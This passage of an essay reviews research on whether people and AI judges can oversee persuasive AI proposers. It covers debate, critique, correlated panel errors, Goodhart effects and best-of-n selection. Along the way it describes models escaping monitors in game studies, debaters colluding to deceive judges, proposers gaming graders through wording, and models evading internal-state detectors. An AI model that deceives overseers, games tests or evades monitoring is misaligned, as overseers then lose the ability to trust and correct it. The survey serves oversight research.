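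The symmetry was incomplete, since debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief. Debunking also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting the theory had little effect on them. People may be more careful about what they repeat to others than about what they mark on a scale. If so, asking evaluators to explain a proposal to a friend could reveal more than asking them to rate it.

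Costello and colleagues also found that corrections reversed the false persuasion. So an organizer who suspects that a draft rests on false claims would do better to have someone check and correct them than to wait for people to forget. Correction works only when the correct answer is available, as it was for the conspiracy theories.

### Does rewording remove it?

A direct test would take a persuasive text, have someone restate it neutrally, and measure how much of its effect remained. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment whose design would suit this test, although it was built to find out whether AI help makes people's writing more persuasive. Each of 7,996 readers gave their views on five political propositions before and after reading one paragraph per proposition. Some paragraphs came from people, some came from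 AI, and one, for comparison, was about an unrelated subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Organizers could replace the human and AI paragraphs with an original proposal and a neutral rewrite, and keep the rest of the design.

The book experiment comes closer to testing a rewrite. The neutral and persuasive chatbots recommended books from the same catalog, and the neutral one used the books' original descriptions. People chose a sponsored book 26.8 percent of the time with the neutral chatbot and 61.2 percent of the time with the persuasive one. Wording doesn't explain the whole difference, since the persuasive chatbot also tailored its advice to the customer and occasionally made things up, but a reframing test would have had a large effect to detect.

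In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political persuasion, by contrast, telling models to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Facts worked better, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, so a forceful style does not explain its lead.

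If the advantage comes from the number of claims, a faithful rewrite should preserve most of it. This is an inference from how the models persuaded people, and a rewording experiment could prove it wrong. A faithful rewrite of a case containing 37 factual claims has to keep all 37, and a plainer style would make them easier to read and might make them more persuasive.

The inference is weaker if the claims persuade by their number. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether each claim adds a little to the effect, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits a given person, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a rewrite that grouped the same facts under three headings might reduce their effect, because the list would look shorter.

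Blind panels are better suited to this kind of persuasion, because most of the supporting facts would normally be in the proposer's case for a draft or in its answers to questions. Limiting the length of those answers might also help.

### Can anyone measure the gap?

This would be easier to apply if organizers could look up how persuasive their proposer was. Developers publish persuasion scores, often from automated tests in which one AI model tries to persuade another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked whether such tests agree. They adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on the same 15 models. In one test, the model tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist trying to get the target's money, and in a third, it rewrites a text to make it more persuasive.

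Seven different models came first on at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first on two of them and last on another. Leaving out one test that gave unreliable results, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For two rankings of *n* models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's position typically differs by about 5.3 places from one test to the other. If the rankings had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be about 6.1. Most of the agreement came from the tests placing the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, which are the likeliest proposers, the average correlation was 0.00.

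One problem is that some models refuse some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 declined every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, so it scored zero. Other refusals were harder to see. When asked to persuade a model of something false, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a correction instead in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, against a median of 63 percent across the models. Its score on that test was low because it was often unwilling to deceive, so the score understated its ability.

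That distinction matters for propose-and-ratify because a model that refuses to play a con artist has no obvious reason to refuse to draft a statement of values. Organizers who chose a proposer for its low manipulation score might therefore get a very persuasive model that was reluctant to manipulate in the test but isn't reluctant to draft the statement.

Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34, so refusals don't fully explain why it was low. The kind of task also seemed to matter. Five tests of open, reasoned persuasion correlated moderately with one another (0.56), while three tests of manipulation barely correlated (0.03). Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this pattern as only indicative because there were so few tests. In the test closest to a proposer's work, models try to win support for a debatable claim on a social or political issue. This test ranked the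 models in almost the same order as general tests of knowledge and instruction-following did.

General capability might therefore be a crude guide to how persuasive a proposer will be when it argues openly. But most of these tests measured persuasion of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a draft that sways it may not sway a human panel. To find out how much a proposer can sway a particular group of evaluators, organizers would have to test it on similar people, using the kind of drafts it will write.

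## Can critics and panels see what a single evaluator misses?

An evaluator who doesn't notice that a draft is persuasive might still catch its flaws by checking it. Researchers have tested how well people check an AI's answers to hard factual questions, where the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

### Checking without help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) began *Confirmation Bias* by reanalyzing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone, which seemed promising for oversight. But on general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered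 when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't, which raises the score without anyone detecting a mistake.

Organizers learn nothing about a draft from this kind of deference. Someone who accepts every answer they can't judge will accept right and wrong ones at the same rate, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 on those questions. The number of such questions grows as the model becomes more capable.

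In a preliminary study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, but people who talked to it were right 69 percent. Others also saw the model's arguments for both answers, which the researchers called a one-turn debate. They were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

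Participants had much more time in the main study. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

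GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74 percent correctly without the list and 73 percent with it. After about 16 hours of research each, they did slightly worse than if they had agreed with GPT-4 every time.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many believed the answer more because they found nothing against it. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research list was of limited help. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of the list's suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

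Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods and an old model, and they say their results reveal little about stronger methods. But someone evaluating a value proposal would probably face the same temptation. They may spend an afternoon looking for problems with a new clause and find none because nobody has lived under it and written about it.

### How critique and debate are meant to work

In a setup researchers call "consultancy," a single AI argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is often in this position. An evaluator who has only the proposer's draft and the proposer's argument for it is in the same position.

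Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, goes further than a critique test by letting the proposer and a critic answer each other before the judge decides. A debate about the guided-reflection clause might go like this:

1. The proposer claims that the clause leaves people in charge of their own values.
2. The critic replies that whoever guides the reflection chooses which questions to raise first.
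3. The proposer answers that the guide will be balanced and honest.
4. The critic claims that two balanced, honest guides could still leave the same nurse wanting different things.
5. The evaluators decide whether that last claim is true.

The final question is much narrower than whether the clause is good. People who have asked two sensible friends for career advice have some relevant experience.

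Supporters of debate expect it to be easier to expose a flaw than to hide one, because a critic can defeat the case for a false claim by finding one part that doesn't hold up. Suppose a case has 10 parts, each resting on 10 smaller claims, which each rest on 10 more. Evaluators working alone would have to check 1,000 small claims, but a critic who knows where the flaw is can lead them to it in three exchanges.

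In theory, debate can greatly extend what a judge can settle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the 2018 result as showing that a judge limited to fairly quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. Computer scientists believe this class includes problems no quick method can solve.

Debate also shifts the capability gap that matters from the one between proposer and evaluators to the one between proposer and critic. The critic can be a copy of the proposer, and so equally capable, even if the evaluators are far less capable. But a copy may overlook the same flaws, or the two may cooperate to deceive the judge.

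### Does a critic help in practice?

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on reading-comprehension questions when only the debaters could see the text. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the researchers acknowledged that this probably made consultancy easy to beat. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

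Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a proposer does with its own draft. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer, so the likelihood ratio of the judge's approval was about 1. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted slightly fewer right ones.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed measuring this advantage directly. If a judge believes an AI with probability 0.8 when it argues for the truth and 0.6 when it argues for a falsehood, its advantage from being truthful is

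log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29

This is the logarithm of 0.8 / 0.6. That ratio is about 1.33, and it is a likelihood ratio if we treat the judge's belief as approval. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, debate gave the truth a larger advantage than any other method. Letting the judge question a single consultant gave the truth a smaller advantage than leaving the judge alone. The trial used one small AI model as the judge, but it is a reason to doubt that evaluators can protect themselves by questioning the proposer.

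The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as safety concerns about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

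Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Those who heard from a single consultant did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started 10 points lower, so part of its gain may have been a return toward the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Evaluators who use AI models to screen drafts therefore can't assume that debates will help the models as they helped people.

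*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a design closer to a critique test. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

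The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. In one combination where the critic didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations. It matches what happened to the freelancers, who often followed a checklist without finding the mistake.

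In the same study, a single opening critique worked about as well as a full debate. If that holds for value proposals, organizers could give evaluators one good critique and enough time to check it, instead of a long exchange that gives the proposer more chances to persuade them.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A critic can lead evaluators to the one bad claim in 1,000 only if the critic knows where it is. Suppose a café owner shows a bank manager a business plan with 100 assumptions about things such as rent, customers and the price of milk. Together they add up to more profit than the whole street earns in a year, so the manager knows that something is wrong, but each assumption looks reasonable. If the owner doesn't know which one is wrong either, questioning the owner won't help. If only one is wrong and the manager has to guess, the manager has a 1 percent chance of picking it.

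In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano drew attention to what researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can win by producing a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Letting the critic win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, sound argument.

A proposer could run into this problem without meaning to. Suppose it claims that the clauses of an 84-page document never combine to let an assistant overrule a healthy adult, and goes through several hundred combinations to support this. A critic might have good reason to doubt the conclusion but be unable to say which combination disproves it.

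In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a response called prover-estimator debate. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to pick out the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on the disputed claim.

In the café example, an estimator who knows that one assumption in 100 is wrong, but not which, can give each a 99 percent chance of being right. The owner can't improve on those estimates without knowing which one is wrong. The conclusion needs all 100 assumptions to be right, and the estimates imply that one is wrong on average, so the plan no longer persuades the bank.

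The same estimates would also discredit a sound plan that needed all 100 assumptions. A dishonest estimator could lower each estimate by one percentage point, and the owner would struggle to prove that 99 percent should have been 100. The guarantee therefore assumes that true claims have "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't change when many estimates shift slightly. It also assumes that the honest side has about as much computing power as its opponent. Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees of debate theory in general apply only once training has brought the debaters to their best strategies.

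Some arguments for a value proposal would probably be stable. A clause with five separate advantages may still be a good idea if one of them turns out to be doubtful. But a promise that a document will never cause a certain kind of harm depends on every case, so small doubts can defeat it. Evaluators may care most about such promises.

The recent experiments provide little evidence about how common the problem is. Carro and colleagues limited each side to about 300 words, which left little room to hide a flaw in a long argument.

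### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight becomes harder as the overseen model gets stronger. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify the one hidden enemy among them.
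- **Debate:** a judge tries to pick the right answer after two models have argued.
- **Backdoor Code:** an inspector looks for a hidden malicious function in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each side of each game. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the chance that the overseer wins is

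p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9 percent of the time when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A 400-point gap in that ranking means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11.

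At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. For Debate it was 51.7 percent, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All four estimates fall as the gap widens. They already include the benefit of using models of intermediate strength, each overseeing the next, wherever that would improve the odds.

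In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the overseers' play more than their opponents'. If that continued, the same 400-point gap would put an overseer at less of a disadvantage when both models are very capable than when both are weak. This would help AI evaluators that improve along with the proposer, but not an unaided human panel, whose abilities stay roughly the same.

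Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and instructed them to play the deceiver, so the exact percentages may not apply to current proposers. The estimates also depend on fitted trends that may not continue. Still, they show why a method that works at one capability gap needs to be tested again when the gap grows.

### What carries over to questions of value?

Every experiment in this section except the role-played escapes had an answer key or a known culprit. Value proposals have neither, but evaluating one involves some questions of fact. For example, someone could run a trial to test whether two honest guides could leave the same nurse wanting different things. The evidence on debate should apply reasonably well to claims like this if the critic understands them better than the evaluators do.

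A debate might change people's minds about whether it is acceptable for an assistant to shape what a person wants, but nobody could score the result as Carro and colleagues scored answers about mirror life. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and they warn that without an objective truth to refer to, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly caution that methods that do well in such experiments may work well only where the truth is known.

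Both sides of a dispute about values can also have good reasons, so a win may show only who argued better. A debate could still help by making evaluators aware of consequences they had overlooked. Organizers could measure this by quizzing evaluators on those consequences before and after the debate, without having to decide how the evaluators should have voted.

It is harder to predict whether people would defer to an AI about values as they did about surgery. Most people have opinions about right and wrong and may be less willing to give them up. But they may still defer to the AI about what a clause would do in practice, which their votes often depend on.

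### How many judges is a panel worth?

Adding evaluators looks like a simpler remedy than adding critics, since one person may notice what another misses. How much it helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If *n* judges are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the variance of their average error is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

where σ² is the variance of one judge's errors. Independent judges have *r* = 0, which leaves σ² / n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as the panel:

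effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.5, a panel of 12 counts as about 1.8 independent judges and a panel of 100 as about 2.0. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here, however many people join.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to nine AI models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent models. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

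When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Other researchers have found similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check labels for online shopping data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had panels choose the better of two AI responses. One panel consisted of five small models, each given two sets of instructions, and another consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

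| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models with varied instructions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

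The three leading models were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies doesn't reliably solve this. In *SynthAVE*, models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family, but in Kohli's panel, the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Asking the models in Kohli's panel to reason step by step made the panel's errors more correlated.

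Combining leading models with small ones gave the largest effective number, which measures independent information but doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. On the main dataset, the majority vote of the three leading models was right more often than that of the mixed panel (93.3 percent, compared with 91.5). The mixed panel did better (71.3 percent, compared with 68.0) on a second dataset of preferences about AI responses, which focuses on safety and is closer to a question of values. The leading models were also much less accurate on that dataset than on the main one, and their errors were slightly more correlated.

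People may share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that 10 human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and uses the same group's majority view as the right answer.

Even a small correlation between evaluators' errors reduces the benefit of a large panel. With a correlation of 0.1, 500 evaluators would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

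### Should the members talk to each other?

Discussion could help a panel if one member has seen a flaw and can explain it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the largest gains for people came from reading a debate and then voting separately. Accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent when small groups were scored by majority vote, and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when confident members' votes were given more weight. Discussing the question after reading the debate made almost no further difference.

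Discussion among AI judges tended to spread the majority's view. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority members who had the right answer gave it up 16.5 percent of the time, while minority members who had the wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that combined different models and gave them different personas, the pattern reversed, with corresponding rates of 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change their accuracy.

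Organizers should therefore record each evaluator's vote before any discussion, because a lone objection is easy to lose in a group that otherwise agrees. If only one person has noticed the problem with the guide, that person's vote may be the only useful one on the panel.

### What blinding leaves behind

Hiding the proposer's pitch from a panel removes one cause of shared errors, because its members can't all be misled by the same story or fact in the pitch. But they may still share tastes and gaps in knowledge. For example, nearly everyone likes the idea of thinking carefully before making a decision, and nobody has yet spent a year with an AI guiding them through that process. If these two causes kept the correlation between members' errors at 0.5, doubling a blind panel from 50 people to 100 would raise its effective number of independent members from 1.96 to 1.98.

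Mixing in deliberately flawed drafts would let organizers estimate this correlation, though only for familiar kinds of flaw.

A taste that all the evaluators share can count as an error only if their endorsement is evidence that the guide is good, rather than the standard for whether it is good. If none of them know what the guide could do to people, that is a problem in either case, and blinding can't fix it.

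## Does choosing proposals by test results spoil the tests?

Organizers will use the test results to drop a draft that fails, send it back for changes, or adopt whichever draft scores best. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, applies to this use of the tests. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), it holds that a pattern people have found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here the pattern is that sound proposals pass more often than unsound ones. A likelihood ratio measured on untouched drafts may not hold for drafts that people chose or rewrote because of their results.

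Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. In the regressional kind, selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the scores. The contest among 100 drafts was an example, since half of the winner's lead came from presentation. In the extremal kind, a score tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not at the extremes. An example would be an approval rate so high that only vague drafts can reach it.

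Both of these can occur when people only choose among existing drafts. The causal kind requires someone to intervene. Sound proposals may do well with critics because their authors worked through the objections. If someone adds a page of replies to a weak proposal, its score may rise even though nobody has worked through the objections. The adversarial kind involves another party that knows the measure and uses that knowledge to pursue its own goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that its experiments were not expected to capture this kind, because the models studied were not powerful enough for such strategies, and cautions that its findings might break down once models are.

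### Filtering and training

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that people can act on a test's results without ruining the test, if they do it in the right way. His example was about ways of training AI models, but it also applies to proposals. Suppose that one proposal in ten is sound, and that the test passes 90 percent of sound proposals and fails 90 percent of unsound ones. Suppose also that the test is easy to evade, so a small change to any unsound proposal that failed would make it pass.

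Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 are sound, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are unsound, and 90 of those pass too. Organizers who discard every failure and start again from a fresh idea will approve one of these 180, which has a 50 percent chance of being sound. They will need to try between five and six ideas on average. The test has a likelihood ratio of 9, so passing it raises the odds that an idea is sound from 1 to 9 to even.

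If they instead train the proposer until its drafts pass, training will probably turn unsound drafts that fail into unsound drafts that pass, because evading the test is easy. Nearly all 1,000 ideas would then pass, so an idea that passes would still have only about a 10 percent chance of being sound. The 50 percent figure for filtering follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott acknowledged that the result for training rests on a judgment about how training tends to go.

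He illustrated the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize around the corner. The first person to read it looks up the translation, so Bob gives the money to an ordinary passer-by.

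MacDermott was responding to the view that developers who detect bad aims in a model can only halt AI development or train against the detector. Filtering gives them another option, but he conceded that it may not help much. If only 1 percent of ideas are sound, and sound ideas are only twice as likely to pass a test, then the odds that a passing idea is sound are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 percent. He added that several decent tests could be as effective as one very good test if they were independent. Passing four such tests, each twice as likely to pass a sound idea, would raise the probability to about 14 percent.

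The filtering calculation also assumes that each new idea has the same chance of being sound, regardless of how earlier ones did. But ideas from a single proposer are likely to be good or bad together. Suppose that 19 percent of its ideas are sound on half the topics and 1 percent on the other half, and that the organizers can't tell which kind of topic they have. The average is still 10 percent, and an idea that passes on the first try still has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If nine ideas fail and the tenth passes, however, its chance is only 28 percent, because the topic is probably one where few ideas are sound. If the organizers kept testing ideas on every topic until one passed, 38 percent of the proposals they approved would be sound.

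Computer programs show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had AI models write programs until one passed a short set of checks, then ran a longer set to see whether it worked. The rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy tasks within a few tries and mostly hard ones remained. If a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, it was best for all four models to give up after five attempts or fewer. Organizers could likewise decide in advance how many ideas to try before concluding that a topic is beyond the proposer.

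### Redrafting until a proposal passes

After 500 people have spent a month considering a draft, organizers will probably return it with comments and test the new version rather than throw it away. If the guided-reflection clause failed, for instance, the proposer might keep the guide but describe it in warmer terms.

Suppose that redrafting changes the wording and leaves the idea alone, that each idea gets up to *k* attempts, and that the results of the attempts are independent. A sound idea fails every time with probability 0.1ᵏ, and an unsound one with probability 0.9ᵏ. Therefore

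P(sound | passes within k attempts) = 0.1(1 − 0.1ᵏ) / [0.1(1 − 0.1ᵏ) + 0.9(1 − 0.9ᵏ)]

| Attempts allowed | Sound ideas that pass (of 100) | Unsound ideas that pass (of 900) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that a passing idea is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 244 | 3.7 | 29% |
| 10 | 100 | 586 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 30 | 100 | 862 | 1.04 | 10% |

Redrafting lets the ten sound ideas that failed by bad luck pass, nine of them on the second attempt. After that, almost every additional idea that passes is unsound. By 30 attempts, the organizers get about the same result as if they had trained a model against the test, although nobody has adjusted a model.

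The independence assumption is a simplification, because some unsound ideas will fail however often the proposer rewrites them. In the extreme case, one unsound idea in ten always passes and the rest never do. If one sound idea in ten always fails, redrafting leaves the chance at 50 percent.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how wrong the assumption can be. A small Llama model solved math problems on an average of 27 percent of its tries. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96 percent of them, but they solved only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. AI judges also often made the same mistakes. On another set of math problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

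The simplification can also make redrafting look safer than it is, because a proposer that learns from each failure improves its chances every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revision to a model's written instructions that raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revised instructions had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects had not changed.

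A redraft sometimes removes the flaw. Suppose each redraft of an unsound idea has a 10 percent chance of making it sound. With up to three attempts, a proposal that passes is 52 percent likely to be sound, slightly better than under filtering. The results are close because such a redraft is about as good as a fresh idea with a 10 percent chance of being sound. If the chance of a repair is 20 percent, the figure rises from 52 to 64 percent.

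It matters what the proposer learns from a failure. A critic may name the flaw, which gives the proposer something to repair, although the proposer may only add a phrase such as "balanced and honest". The other three tests show that approval dropped, but not why. If support for a draft falls by 12 points over a month, the proposer's easiest response is to write something that people will like for longer.

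### Picking the highest scorer

Organizers could instead ask for *n* drafts, test them all and adopt the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-n selection. This sounds like a stricter kind of filtering, because the winner has to beat its rivals as well as pass. But taking the first draft that passes gives the organizers a typical passing draft, while taking the highest scorer gives them one from the very top of the range. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1 percent of everything the proposer might write is

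1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 11 percent with 12 drafts, 47 percent with 64, and almost 100 percent with 1,000. As Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out, a defect confined to the top percentile can therefore decide what people select while barely affecting the average accuracy of the scores.

A small addition to MacDermott's example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1 in 100 unsound drafts gets a perfect score because it is vague enough to please everybody. Sound drafts never get one because they spell out their trade-offs. All the other drafts that pass tie for second place, and the organizers break ties at random. The test is still right 90 percent of the time about both sound and unsound drafts, and the first draft to pass still has a 50 percent chance of being sound. But the highest scorer's chance of being sound is 47 percent among 10 drafts, 21 percent among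 100, and less than 1 percent among 500, much as a large enough search ends up selecting one of Armstrong's marketing worlds. A larger contest would make the winner more trustworthy if sound drafts were the only ones that could get a perfect score.

In practice, choosing the highest-scoring answer can work better or worse than relying on judges' verdicts. On one set of math problems, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined score from several automated graders was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for an answer chosen from those that AI judges accepted. On difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent when relying on a single judge's verdict.

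*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. It shows that as the number of draws, *n*, grows, true quality may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi works through an exact example with five possible outputs. Average quality rises from 0.31 for a single draw to a peak of 0.68 for the best of eight, then falls toward 0.10 as *n* increases further.

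Which pattern occurs depends on how common very large errors are in the scores. Gui and colleagues analyze scores that equal true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, where huge ones are extremely rare, enlarging the contest keeps improving the winner. If huge errors are common enough, the winner eventually becomes no better than a draft picked at random as the contest grows. It can be worse than random if the lowest-quality drafts have the most erratic scores, as might happen if vague drafts delighted some panels and annoyed others. In the real sets of AI answers that Gui and colleagues examined, none of which were value proposals, failures at the top of the range were rare and all involved writing code.

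Organizers could weaken the selection by choosing among proposals at random, with better odds for higher scores. This gave only a modest benefit in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots. Extrapolating from a small contest is also risky. Gui and colleagues prove that no set of candidates, however well it behaves, can guarantee what will happen in a larger set, so success with 20 drafts would be weak evidence of success with 2,000.

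### Is there a line between filtering and training?

A published reply to MacDermott rejected the idea that it is always better to keep a test out of training, and also the idea that it is always better to put it in. The reply begins with the same rule of odds but allows both factors to depend on how people produce the proposals:

odds after a pass = odds that this method yields a sound proposal × likelihood ratio under this method

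Training against a test usually lowers the ratio, but it may also raise the odds that a proposal is sound to begin with. In MacDermott's example, filtering turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. If training cut the ratio from 9 down to 1, it could still match filtering by raising the share of sound proposals from 10 percent to 50 percent, and any further increase would put it ahead. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a pass and its values have not yet settled. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the idea some support. In its experiments with detectors that read a model's internal state, models quickly evaded a fixed detector, but training against continuously updated ones improved their behavior.

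Another objection in the reply is that it may be impossible to keep a test fully separate from training, because almost any training objective is correlated to some degree with almost any test of good behavior. A proposer trained on people's ratings has already had a lot of practice at winning approval, which is what all four behavioral tests measure. That training may have weakened the tests even if the organizers never reveal a result. It would have less effect on a test of something that people's ratings don't reward, such as whether households argue less after a year under a clause.

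MacDermott accepted part of this in advance. He noted that developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes, and that they usually aim for the best score they can get. But he observed that models overfit much less to data held back for checking than to the data they train on, so a difference of degree can still be large.

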